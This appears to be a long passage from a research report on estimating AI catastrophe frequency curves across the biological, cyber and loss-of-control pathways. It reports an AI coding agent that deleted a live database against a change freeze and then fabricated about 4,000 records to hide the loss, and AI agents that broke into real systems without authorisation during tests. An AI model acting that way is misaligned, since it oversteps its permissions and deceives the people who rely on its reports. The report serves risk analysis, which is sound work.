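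Insurers' claims records might eventually provide the list, but according to Trout and colleagues, over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in ordinary policies, such as cyber or professional liability insurance, that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. A loss caused by AI may therefore be recorded as something else. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, but it relies on what insurers publicly say they cover and has no data on how often losses occur or how large they are.

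Market concentration is a stronger reason to expect a heavy tail. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Leung and colleagues identify this concentration as the clearest new problem for insurers. Very large financial losses are therefore more plausible than a list of separate incidents would suggest. Concentration is weaker evidence about deaths, which depend on how many of those businesses run systems that keep people alive.

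### Probabilities that nobody has

Most of these incidents, such as an airline chatbot inventing a refund, are not precursors to mass deaths. Misuse reports and cases of AI agents acting without permission are more promising, but each would need an estimate of the conditional probability that such an incident leads to mass deaths before it could contribute to a curve.

When a company reports that it blocked someone seeking help with a weapon, we still don't know the chance that this person would otherwise have killed many people. The company can see what the user asked, but it usually can't tell whether they had materials, skill, accomplices or a serious intention, or whether they moved to another company's model. It also can't count the people it failed to notice. An intelligence agency might know some of this, but only for a few suspects.

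Trout and colleagues describe how Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the loss. Nobody's life depended on that database. To use the incident as a precursor, analysts would need to know how often agents have similar access to systems on which lives do depend, how often they would disobey in the same way there, and how often backups and staff would fail to prevent deaths. Analysts could count cases of such access if operators reported them, and could measure the rate of disobedience in realistic tests, at least for one version of one agent.

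In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also reached real systems without authorisation during tests. These cases come closer to the definition of a precursor, because losing control of an AI system would probably involve unauthorised access early on. Analysts need to estimate the probability that such an intrusion would have continued into systems that people's lives depend on and killed many people before anyone stopped it.

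Nobody can calculate the chance of mass deaths from an AI agent's intrusion into a computer network the way the NRC calculates the chance of core damage. A reactor has a fixed set of pumps, valves and generators between a power cut and a meltdown. The possible routes from an intrusion to mass deaths are not fixed, and most have no recorded failure rate. The agent may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, since testers can give it unusual goals and switch off safeguards. Analysts could defend a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion for the same intrusion, and they have no agreed way to choose between the two.

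Any estimate would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. A conditional probability based on one generation of agents may be too low for the next, or too high if developers have fixed the weakness. The NRC, by contrast, can compare precursors over a decade because the reactors are largely the same machines.

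Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a shared database that includes near misses. This would make the count of precursors more reliable and show whether the early steps of a dangerous scenario were becoming more common. The rest of the calculation would still depend on expert judgement.

### Do small harms and catastrophes have the same causes?

Extrapolation from small events works only if large events come from the same process. Clauset and Woodard argue that this may be true of terrorism, because the groups, weapons and conflicts behind an attack with 20 deaths could also produce one with 2,000. Bad medical advice from a chatbot and an engineered pandemic seem much less likely to share a process.

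Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary AI accidents kill 10 or more people once a year and follow a power law with an exponent of 2. Extrapolating from these accidents gives a frequency of 1 in 10 billion a year for events with a million deaths. Suppose also that an unrelated process, such as deliberate biological attacks, kills a million people once in 10,000 years on average. The frequency of events with 10 or more deaths rises from 1 to 1.0001 a year, which no incident database could detect. But the frequency of events with a million deaths is a million times higher than the extrapolation. More data on ordinary accidents would make the analyst more confident in the extrapolation without correcting this error.

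A single system can also change its behaviour abruptly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) analyses AI systems with a threshold beyond which a small change in one of the system's parameters causes a sudden jump. Random fluctuations near the threshold can then produce a heavy-tailed distribution of damage. Perrier notes that an analyst who knows how the parameters vary doesn't automatically know how catastrophes are distributed. Whether real AI systems have such thresholds is an empirical question that a mathematical model can't settle. If they do, a long run of minor failures below a threshold is weak evidence about what happens above it.

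*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing a distribution from something similar when data are lacking. If a company replaces its warehouse staff with AI-driven robots, for example, the analyst can start with records from older robots. To allow for failures that only AI would cause, the analyst assumes a small probability ε that the outcome comes from a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution instead. Experts choose ε and the shape of the tail, and the analyst revises both as data arrive.

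Perrier demonstrates the method on an imaginary delivery business. In one simulation, using AI at every stage reduced the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 17 to 5 per cent, but raised the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes from 50 to 63 units. This illustrates how AI could improve ordinary performance while making the worst failures worse. It isn't evidence that AI does so, because Perrier built the rare failures into the model as an assumption.

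The method is less useful for catastrophes than for warehouses, because the borrowed data matter least at the right-hand end of the curve, where the catastrophes lie. Suppose an analyst uses the terrorism curve, with an exponent of 1.4 above 10 deaths, as the lookalike for AI-assisted attacks, and assumes that 99 per cent of attacks follow it while 1 per cent follow a heavier tail with an exponent of 0.7. At a million deaths, that 1 per cent accounts for 97 per cent of the frequency. The forty years of terrorism data then barely affect the estimate, which depends mostly on the 1 per cent share and the 0.7 exponent, both guessed by experts. New data on small attacks would improve the part of the curve that was already well known.

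The objection is therefore strong against extrapolating from everyday AI harms to mass deaths, but weaker against estimating from precursors. A failed attack on a water supply and a successful one share their first steps, whatever causes the failure, so the frequency of failed attacks constrains the frequency of successful ones. Suppose the records show that attackers gain control of a water supply about once a year. An analyst who claims that such attacks kill 1,000 people once in ten years must also claim that one in ten of them kills that many, and an engineer who knows the plants can dispute that. Carpenter and colleagues' warning against treating the worst event on record as the worst possible one still applies, since a scenario may begin with steps that nobody has thought to report.

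The historical record is more useful for some pathways than for others. Biology has records of epidemics going back centuries, and cybersecurity has decades of data on financial losses, but both mostly predate any possible role for AI. The record for loss of control consists mainly of recent incidents in which AI systems acted without permission, and none has a defensible estimate of the conditional probability that it would have become a catastrophe.

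## The biological pathway

An analyst can base the severity of a biological catastrophe on the record of past epidemics. The frequency is harder to estimate, because no terrorist has yet started an epidemic. A biological curve therefore combines three estimates:

F(N) = b × u × S(N).

The baseline b is the number of epidemics above some minimum size that attacks or laboratory accidents would cause each year without AI. AI multiplies this frequency by the uplift factor u. S(N) is the share of these epidemics that kill at least N people. On a logarithmic plot, increasing b or u raises every point on the curve by the same distance, while S(N) determines the curve's slope.

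### How large epidemics become

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, listed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, counting overlapping outbreaks of the same disease as one epidemic. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics early. They knew both the death toll and the duration for 182 of the epidemics, and most of the others were small.

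Marani and colleagues measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed 5.7 people per thousand a year, and COVID-19 killed about 0.33 per thousand a year in its first 72 weeks. They then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to all epidemics above 0.001 per thousand a year, which is about 8,000 deaths a year at today's population. The fitted shape parameter ξ was 1.40, which gives large epidemics a tail exponent of 1/1.40, or 0.71.

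With that exponent, epidemics ten times as intense are only about five times as rare. Each tenfold band of severity therefore adds about twice as many expected deaths as the band below it. The fitted curve implies that 7 per cent of epidemics above the cut-off reach the intensity of COVID-19 and 0.9 per cent reach that of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

Marani and colleagues calculated frequencies by combining this curve with the number of epidemics that began each year between 2000 and 2019. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 now occurs about once in 129 years, and one as intense as that of 1918 about once in 879 years. These figures correct the 59 and 400 years they first published. The original 95 per cent interval for an epidemic like that of 1918 was 332 to 489 years, which excludes the corrected estimate. The intervals allowed for errors in the historical death tolls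 but not for errors in the analysis.

The exponent didn't change, and a curve for human-caused epidemics would use it, but there are several reasons for caution. Intensity is a yearly rate and N is a total, so the analyst has to assume how long an epidemic lasts. The data come from a world without modern medicine and contain nothing useful about epidemics with a few hundred deaths. They also describe natural diseases. An attacker who wants to kill many people would avoid the mildest diseases, which makes small epidemics less likely. On the other hand, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) found that forecasters considered human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths far less likely than the historical curve implies.

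The disagreement about the largest epidemics greatly affects the average number of deaths. Most of the severity distributions that Righetti compared average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. If he leaves out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### Why contagion flattens the curve

A weapon that doesn't spread from person to person, such as anthrax, harms roughly the people exposed at release. To kill ten times as many people, an attacker has to expose about ten times as many, and few attackers can. Explosives have the same limitation, which fits the steeper curve for terrorist attacks, with its exponent of 1.4.

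The death toll from a contagious agent depends mostly on what happens after the release. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, each initial case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in all, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 100 if R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow exponentially until people change their behaviour, the authorities contain it or too few people are left to infect.

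A simple model explains how this can produce a power law. Suppose an outbreak doubles every week, and every week the authorities have a 40 per cent chance of stopping it. To become ten times as large, it has to survive another 3.3 weeks, and the chance of that is 0.6 to the power of 3.3, or about 18 per cent. The chance is the same whether the outbreak is growing from 1,000 cases to 10,000 or from 1 million to 10 million. In general, if the outbreak grows by a factor g each week and the chance of stopping it is q, the exponent is

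a = −ln(1 − q) / ln g,

which is 0.74 in this example. Faster growth or weaker containment makes the curve flatter. The model is only an illustration, and the near match with 0.71 is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Researchers have proposed mechanisms of this general kind for single diseases in small populations, but Marani and colleagues know of no work that connects them to the intensity of epidemics worldwide.

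A complete biological curve would therefore be steep on the left, where attacks with non-contagious agents dominate, and flat on the right.

### Expert estimates of the baseline and the uplift

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). They asked how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. For N = 100,000, this gives a baseline of 0.003 a year and an uplift factor of 5.

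The historical record can't confirm the baseline. Eighty years without a deliberately caused epidemic rule out only frequencies above about 4 per cent a year. The record of accidents is itself uncertain, because experts disagree about whether the 1977 influenza pandemic and some other outbreaks began with laboratory research. One human-caused epidemic of the required size since 1945 would suggest a frequency of 1.25 per cent a year, four times the experts' figure. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) say that uncertain data and the role of hands-on skill make uplift in biology hard to quantify, which makes credible baselines harder to set.

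According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, which met the condition for the higher estimate. Most participants hadn't expected this until after 2030. Read literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 is therefore 1.5 per cent. But some of them may have assumed that a model that scored this well could also guide a beginner through real laboratory work, which is a separate ability.

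The experts' estimates imply that safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in a scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25 per cent without the safeguards. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies kept their models' weights private and prevented users from getting around the safeguards, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. But the estimates assume that these measures work as intended, and weights that are already public can't be made private again.

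Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the narrower risk that an individual or a very small group uses an engineered virus to cause an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. His model multiplies the number of people with different levels of scientific training by the share who could carry out an attack, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. Without AI, the result is 0.15 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

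Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helps with planning. The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The frequency of epidemics rises only sevenfold, to 1.05 per cent a year (range 0.15 to 12.75 per cent), because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that he considers less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

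The weakest number in the model is the share of capable people who would try. Past attempts to use unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 science graduates per million each year. Righetti's comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests 0.1 per million, and survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti chose 0.03. He expects this number to be harder for researchers to estimate than the others, though governments with secret information may do better.

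An analyst can't put the two baselines on one curve. Righetti's F(10,000) is 0.0015 a year and the surveyed experts' F(100,000) is 0.003, so the curve would rise with the number of deaths. The estimates are compatible because the survey question also covered states, larger groups and accidents.

AI could also increase the severity. In another scenario, AI helps attackers find new viruses, and Righetti raises the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The frequency rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 per cent a year, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. The higher death toll moves the curve to the right.

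Those figures for expected deaths are medians across simulations, but the area under an F-N curve is a mean, which is higher when the estimates are this skewed. Righetti's median without AI is 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000. If the distribution is roughly log-normal, its mean is about 8,000.

### What a laboratory trial adds

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested one link in this chain (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off.

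Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three main tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The rise of ten percentage points in Righetti's scenario would mean a ratio of about 2.5, which is just inside that interval. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

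The group with language models had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69 per cent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues combined all the task results after the trial and estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three main tasks together, the estimate was 1.3. If that factor applied to everyone in Righetti's model, his baseline would rise from 0.15 to 0.2 per cent a year, far short of 1.05.

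The trial is the best direct evidence on uplift so far, since earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Uplift could be higher than the trial measured, because the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and newer tools make fewer such mistakes. More practised users might also have got more help from the same models. In 2025, as Righetti notes, OpenAI was already warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Such a warning can justify safeguards, but without a success rate it can't be used to calculate how far to move the curve.

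In other respects the trial was easier than a real attack would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to complete the whole process. They did not measure how many people would want to attempt an attack, or how much AI helps people who are already skilled.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what the trial implied for the overall risk of an outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the chance at 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median was 0.2 per cent.

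This survey defined the event more broadly and took place after o3 had matched the virologists, yet its median was far below 1.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, but it suggests that the earlier experts' answer depended on what they thought the test score would mean in practice. It is also a good reason not to treat 1.5 per cent as the current estimate.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a future trial in which 25 per cent of people with language models succeed, compared with 5 per cent of those without. The median forecast of the risk rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory raised it by a factor of only 2.3. This makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents and people who don't need the help. If a third of the baseline risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays constant, a fivefold uplift multiplies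 the total by 2/3 + 5/3 = 2.3. The same calculation gives a risk of 1.2 per cent if half of the novices succeed, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3 per cent.

The table compares how far these estimates would raise the curve.

| Estimate and condition | Event | Baseline per year | With AI, per year | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI matches top virologists | over 100,000 deaths, any human cause | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
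| Forecasting Research Institute: AI helps half of non-experts make influenza, with safeguards | same | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Righetti: AI helps graduates in the laboratory and with planning | at least 10,000 deaths, lone attackers | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| Righetti's reviewers: same condition | same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Parry and colleagues: a new trial finds a fivefold uplift | at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |

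On a plot where each factor of ten takes up 2 centimetres, a factor of 7 raises the curve by 1.7 centimetres and a factor of 1.3 raises it by about 2 millimetres. The rows are not independent evidence, because Righetti also worked on the 2025 survey and the trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran both surveys.

### An invented biological curve

None of these sources contains a full F-N curve, so the worked arithmetic from here on uses an invented one. It is the first of three curves in an illustrative profile, one for each pathway, and it covers only the biological attacks that AI adds:

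F(N) = 0.002 × (N/100)^−0.4,

from 100 deaths up to a cap of one billion. Attacks with 100 or more deaths happen once in 500 years on average. The next table compares the invented curve with a rough one based on Righetti's estimates. The increase from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent gives an added frequency of 0.009 a year at 10,000 deaths, and the exponent of 0.71 from Marani and colleagues extends it to larger tolls.

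| Deaths, N | Invented curve, per year | Righetti's increase, extended with a = 0.71, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00032 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 0.00013 | 0.0018 |
| 1 million | 0.00005 | 0.00034 |
| 10 million | 0.00002 | 0.000067 |

The invented curve is 28 times lower at 10,000 deaths but only about 3 times lower at 10 million, because it is flatter. In the simple model of an outbreak that doubles every week, an exponent of 0.4 corresponds to a 24 per cent chance of stopping the outbreak each week. Marani and colleagues' fitted distribution is about this flat at 65,000 deaths a year but becomes steeper for larger epidemics. If the invented curve had an exponent of 0.71 throughout, its frequency at a million deaths would be 17 times lower.

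The cap is also an assumption, and because the curve is so flat, it has a large effect on the expected number of deaths. Just below one billion deaths, the invented frequency is still about 1 in 315,000 a year. The expected number of deaths, which is the area under the whole curve, is about 5,300 a year, and 60 per cent of that comes from attacks that reach the cap. Lowering the cap to 10 million would reduce the total to about 330 a year without changing the frequency of any smaller attack.

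## The cyber pathway

Unlike engineered epidemics, cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can count attempts and see how many succeed. But nearly all the records give the harm in money. To kill many people, an attack has to disable something that keeps them alive, such as hospitals, a power grid or a water supply, for longer than staff can cope without it. Analysts have little data on attacks that do this.

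*Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares 27 estimates and puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This total combines spending on defence with the cost of a great many thefts, frauds and repairs, so it gives almost no information about the largest single attacks. A 20 per cent rise would add $100 billion a year, but GovAI concludes that the data are too incomplete to detect gradual increases caused by AI.

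### SaferAI's nine models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's six-step method to nine kinds of attack. The table shows whether expected yearly damage rose or fell when attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by phishing | lone amateur | largest rise of the nine |
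| Data theft with bought passwords | one to three criminals | rises, though the success rate doesn't |
| Theft and sale of logins | one to three criminals | rises |
| Flooding a service with traffic | about ten professionals | rises |
| Ransomware against a small firm | about ten professionals | rises |
| Ransomware against a large firm | about ten professionals | falls |
| Sabotage of a regional power grid | leading cyber institution | rises |
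| Sabotage of a multi-state power grid | leading cyber institution | rises |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | top unit of a leading state | falls |

The baselines rest mostly on government, police and security-company data from before attackers widely used AI. In the model of ransomware against small firms, ten groups each make 200 attempts a year and 6.4 per cent succeed, which gives 128 successful attacks. Each costs the victim about $815,000 on average. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the other $165,000 is the ransom averaged over all victims, 30 per cent of whom pay an average of $550,000. The total is about $100 million a year.

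The team checked this against the $813 million in ransoms that criminals worldwide reportedly collected in 2024. The model implies about $600 million when scaled up to all the ransomware attackers the team assumed to exist, which is reasonably close. But the check covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up four-fifths of the estimated damage.

To estimate uplift, the team tied each parameter to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench tests models on real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Some of the links are weak. The team tied ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but concedes that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, although phishing showed the largest uplift.

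Nine human experts estimated the uplift for small-firm ransomware. A language model playing five experts supplied the estimates for the other eight attacks, and the two falls in the table come from those estimates. In its written reasons, the model argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as damage, they calculate the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

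mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could range from $1 million to $21 million. The mean is then $5 million. If the language model keeps $2 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to $1–3 million, the mean falls to $2 million. The language model often narrowed skewed ranges in this way, so the falls in mean damage are poor evidence that AI makes any attack less harmful.

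The factor that contributes most to the uplift varies across the nine models. It is the number of attackers in some and the chance of success or the damage per attack in others, but never the number of attempts per attacker. The team calculates each factor's share of the uplift by comparing the logarithms of the increases. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, the chance of success would account for two-thirds of the uplift, because quadrupling is doubling twice.

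The intervals are very wide. For small-firm ransomware with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 90 per cent range for expected damage is $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. With AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion a year. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

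SaferAI's researchers accept that treating the parameters as independent is a limitation. It ignores that successful attacks attract more attackers and that heavy losses should prompt better defences. The team could link the parameters with copulas, functions that combine separate distributions so that the parameters vary together. Experts would then have to estimate the strength of every link, and the researchers aren't sure that badly estimated links would be better than none.

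The error may be tolerable for expected damage. Suppose it is equally likely that ten groups cause $1 million of damage each and that thirty groups cause $3 million each. The true average is $50 million, but multiplying the average number of groups by the average damage per group gives $40 million. Better defences, which the team's models also leave out, would lower the true figure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that existing methods of measuring cyber risk were designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities and can't represent AI systems that attack on their own or improve quickly.

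### Loss exceedance curves

Insurers use a loss exceedance curve, which is built like an F-N curve but with costs in place of deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ransomware campaign costing $1 billion happens once in 5 years, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) costing $10 billion happens once in 50 years, and a cloud provider failure costing $50 billion happens once in 250 years. The frequency of losses of $50 billion or more is 0.004 a year. For $10 billion or more it is 0.004 + 0.02 = 0.024, and for $1 billion or more it is 0.024 + 0.2 = 0.224.

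Dependence between attacks matters far more for the frequency-severity curve than for expected damage. If 128 small firms suffer separate ransomware attacks, the typical loss per event is about $800,000. If a group attacks them all together through a flaw in software they share, a single event costs $100 million. Expected damage is the same in both cases. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one cause will produce many claims. In *AI demands new approach to cyber underwriting*, CyberCube urges modellers to include AI in accumulation risk calculations, because cloud and AI providers could become shared points of failure. CyberCube has a commercial interest because it sells risk models to insurers, but its argument is sound.

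The largest observed events were worms. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Worst-case versions of the two could plausibly have cost around $100 billion.

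These figures allow a rough estimate of the curve. The record of major worms that Halstead and Righetti use covers 1998 to 2023. One $10 billion worm in those 26 years suggests a frequency of about 0.04 a year, but with only a single event, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 a year. With a tail exponent of 1, a $100 billion worm would come about once every 260 years. Fitting a line through the two worms of 2017 gives an exponent of only 0.3 and a $100 billion worm about every 52 years, but two events are too few for a reliable estimate of the exponent.

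Insurers' claims don't settle the matter, because insurance covers only an estimated 1 per cent of economic losses from cyber incidents, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). If that share were the same for every event, the curve of insured losses would be the curve of all losses shifted left by a factor of 100. But small and medium-sized firms are the most underinsured, so the two curves probably differ in shape as well.

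Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about a future in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop "elite exploits" within three months. These attack tools work against widely used software and spread without any action by its users. Almost everyone agreed that developing them is the hardest part of making a destructive worm. The median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled if such AI was freely available without safeguards. The median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. These results are consistent with the whole loss curve shifting upward by a roughly constant factor, but they come from only 17 to 21 people per round.

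Newer models make some of these estimates look low. When Halstead and Righetti ran the survey, between July 2025 and January 2026, leading models could find software flaws but were poor at developing working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos did much better in 2026. The median expert had expected AI to help a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to this extent by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, although at the time of writing nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) mentions a ransomware operation that ran entirely without a human operator, which suggests one group could make many more attempts. The company adds that the biggest AI attacks of early 2026 did not appear among its insurance claims. Analysts therefore have reason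 to raise their estimates of the number of capable attackers, their attempts and their chance of success, but this evidence doesn't show how many people die when a system fails.

### From an outage to deaths

Murray and colleagues recognise that attacks on infrastructure can kill people but measure all harm in dollars for simplicity. Their two grid scenarios can still serve as a starting point. In one, tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days. In the other, about 1 million customers do. Extra deaths can be estimated as

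N = people affected × days × ordinary deaths per person per day × proportional rise in deaths.

If each customer represents 2.5 people, a blackout for 1 million customers affects 2.5 million people. About 62 of them would die each day anyway, at 25 deaths per million people per day, which is roughly the American rate. The durations and mortality increases in the next table are invented.

| Invented assumptions | Extra deaths, 50,000 customers | Extra deaths, 1 million customers |
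|---|---|---|
| 1 day, deaths rise by 5% | less than 1 | 3 |
| 3 days, deaths rise by 20% | 2 | 38 |
| 14 days, deaths double | 44 | 875 |

For the same number of customers, the highest estimate is 280 times the lowest. The dollar estimates for small-firm ransomware span a similar factor, so an analyst who converted outages to deaths this way could easily get a range of several orders of magnitude. Studies of past blackouts could narrow the range for short outages. They would be less useful for outages long enough that hospitals run out of generator fuel and water pumps stop, because mortality could then rise steeply.

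Even the larger grid scenario doesn't reach 1,000 deaths under these assumptions. If the death rate only doubled, an attack would have to cut power to 40 million people for ten days to kill 10,000, or to the whole United States for about four months to kill a million. A toll of a million therefore requires a much larger rise in mortality, probably because food and water supplies fail too.

A worm could also kill people by disabling hospitals. Suppose it disables 1,000 large hospitals for a week, and each normally has one death a day. The 7,000 deaths expected in that week would not count towards the toll, but any increase would. A 2 per cent rise would add 140 deaths and a 30 per cent rise would add 2,100. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a flaw in widely used software could cause more deaths than a large regional blackout.

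The death toll also depends on the attackers' intent. In both of SaferAI's grid scenarios, the attackers limit the damage because they want to avoid full-scale retaliation. A model based on such attackers may greatly underestimate the deaths that a less restrained group would cause with the same access. Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly released major worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made this much harder. If AI makes it easy again, they expect many people to try. Most of those worms did not depend on a state's willingness to risk war, so the restraint of today's most capable attackers may be a poor guide to how future attackers would behave.

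Dividing financial losses by the value of a statistical life does not give an estimate of deaths. That value is the sum that people or governments would spend to prevent one death, and it is unrelated to how many deaths accompany a given loss. At a round $10 million per death, the calculation would turn NotPetya's $10 billion loss into 1,000 deaths. Yet an attack on hospitals might kill hundreds of people while causing much smaller financial losses than a $10 billion theft that kills nobody.

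Converting the whole loss curve from dollars to deaths would only relabel its horizontal axis. The rough frequency of 0.04 a year for a $10 billion worm would become F(1,000), about 4,000 times HSE's limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths. This would look like an alarming safety finding, although it came entirely from economic losses.

### An invented cyber curve

The second part of the invented illustrative profile covers deaths from the cyberattacks that AI adds:

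F(N) = 0.005 × (N/100)^−1,

from 100 deaths up to a cap of one million. The starting frequency of once in 200 years would result if, for example, AI added one severe infrastructure attack every 20 years and one in ten of them killed 100 or more people. The table sets the curve beside the invented biological one.

| Deaths, N | Invented cyber curve, per year | Invented biological curve, per year |
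|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00032 |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.00013 |
| 1 million | 0.0000005 | 0.00005 |

The curves cross at about 460 deaths. The cyber curve is steeper because killing more people generally requires a larger attack, as with explosives. The exponent of 1 is an assumption, and shared software could make the real curve flatter.

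The area under the cyber curve is about 5 deaths a year, compared with 5,300 for the biological curve. Each tenfold band between 100 and one million deaths contributes about 1.15 deaths a year, so the cap matters much less than it does for biology. Lowering it from one million to 100,000 would reduce expected deaths by less than a quarter.

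## Loss of control and extinction as a single point on the curve

The biological and cyber curves spread risk over many death tolls. Loss of control is often treated as having one outcome, in which AI systems permanently escape human control and everyone dies. On an F-N plot, this is a point mass, meaning a frequency attached to a single severity.

Suppose an event that kills everyone has a frequency of q per year. It also counts towards F(N) at every smaller death toll, so it adds q to the curve at every N up to the world's population of about 8 billion. Plotted alone, it is a horizontal line at height q that drops vertically at that point. When other risks are added, the combined curve cannot fall below q at any N up to the same point.

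A criterion line keeps falling as N grows, so it must pass below that floor if it extends far enough. A line of the form C/N does so at N = C/q. The third and last part of the invented illustrative profile is

F(N) = 0.0001 for every N up to 8 billion,

or extinction once in 10,000 years. HSE's line, 0.01/N, crosses this floor at 100 deaths. Making extinction ten times less likely would only move the crossing to 1,000 deaths. At 8 billion deaths the line allows 1 in 800 billion a year, so any q above that breaks the limit somewhere.

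The expected toll is 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 deaths a year, about 150 times as many as under the invented biological curve.

### Three ways to show it

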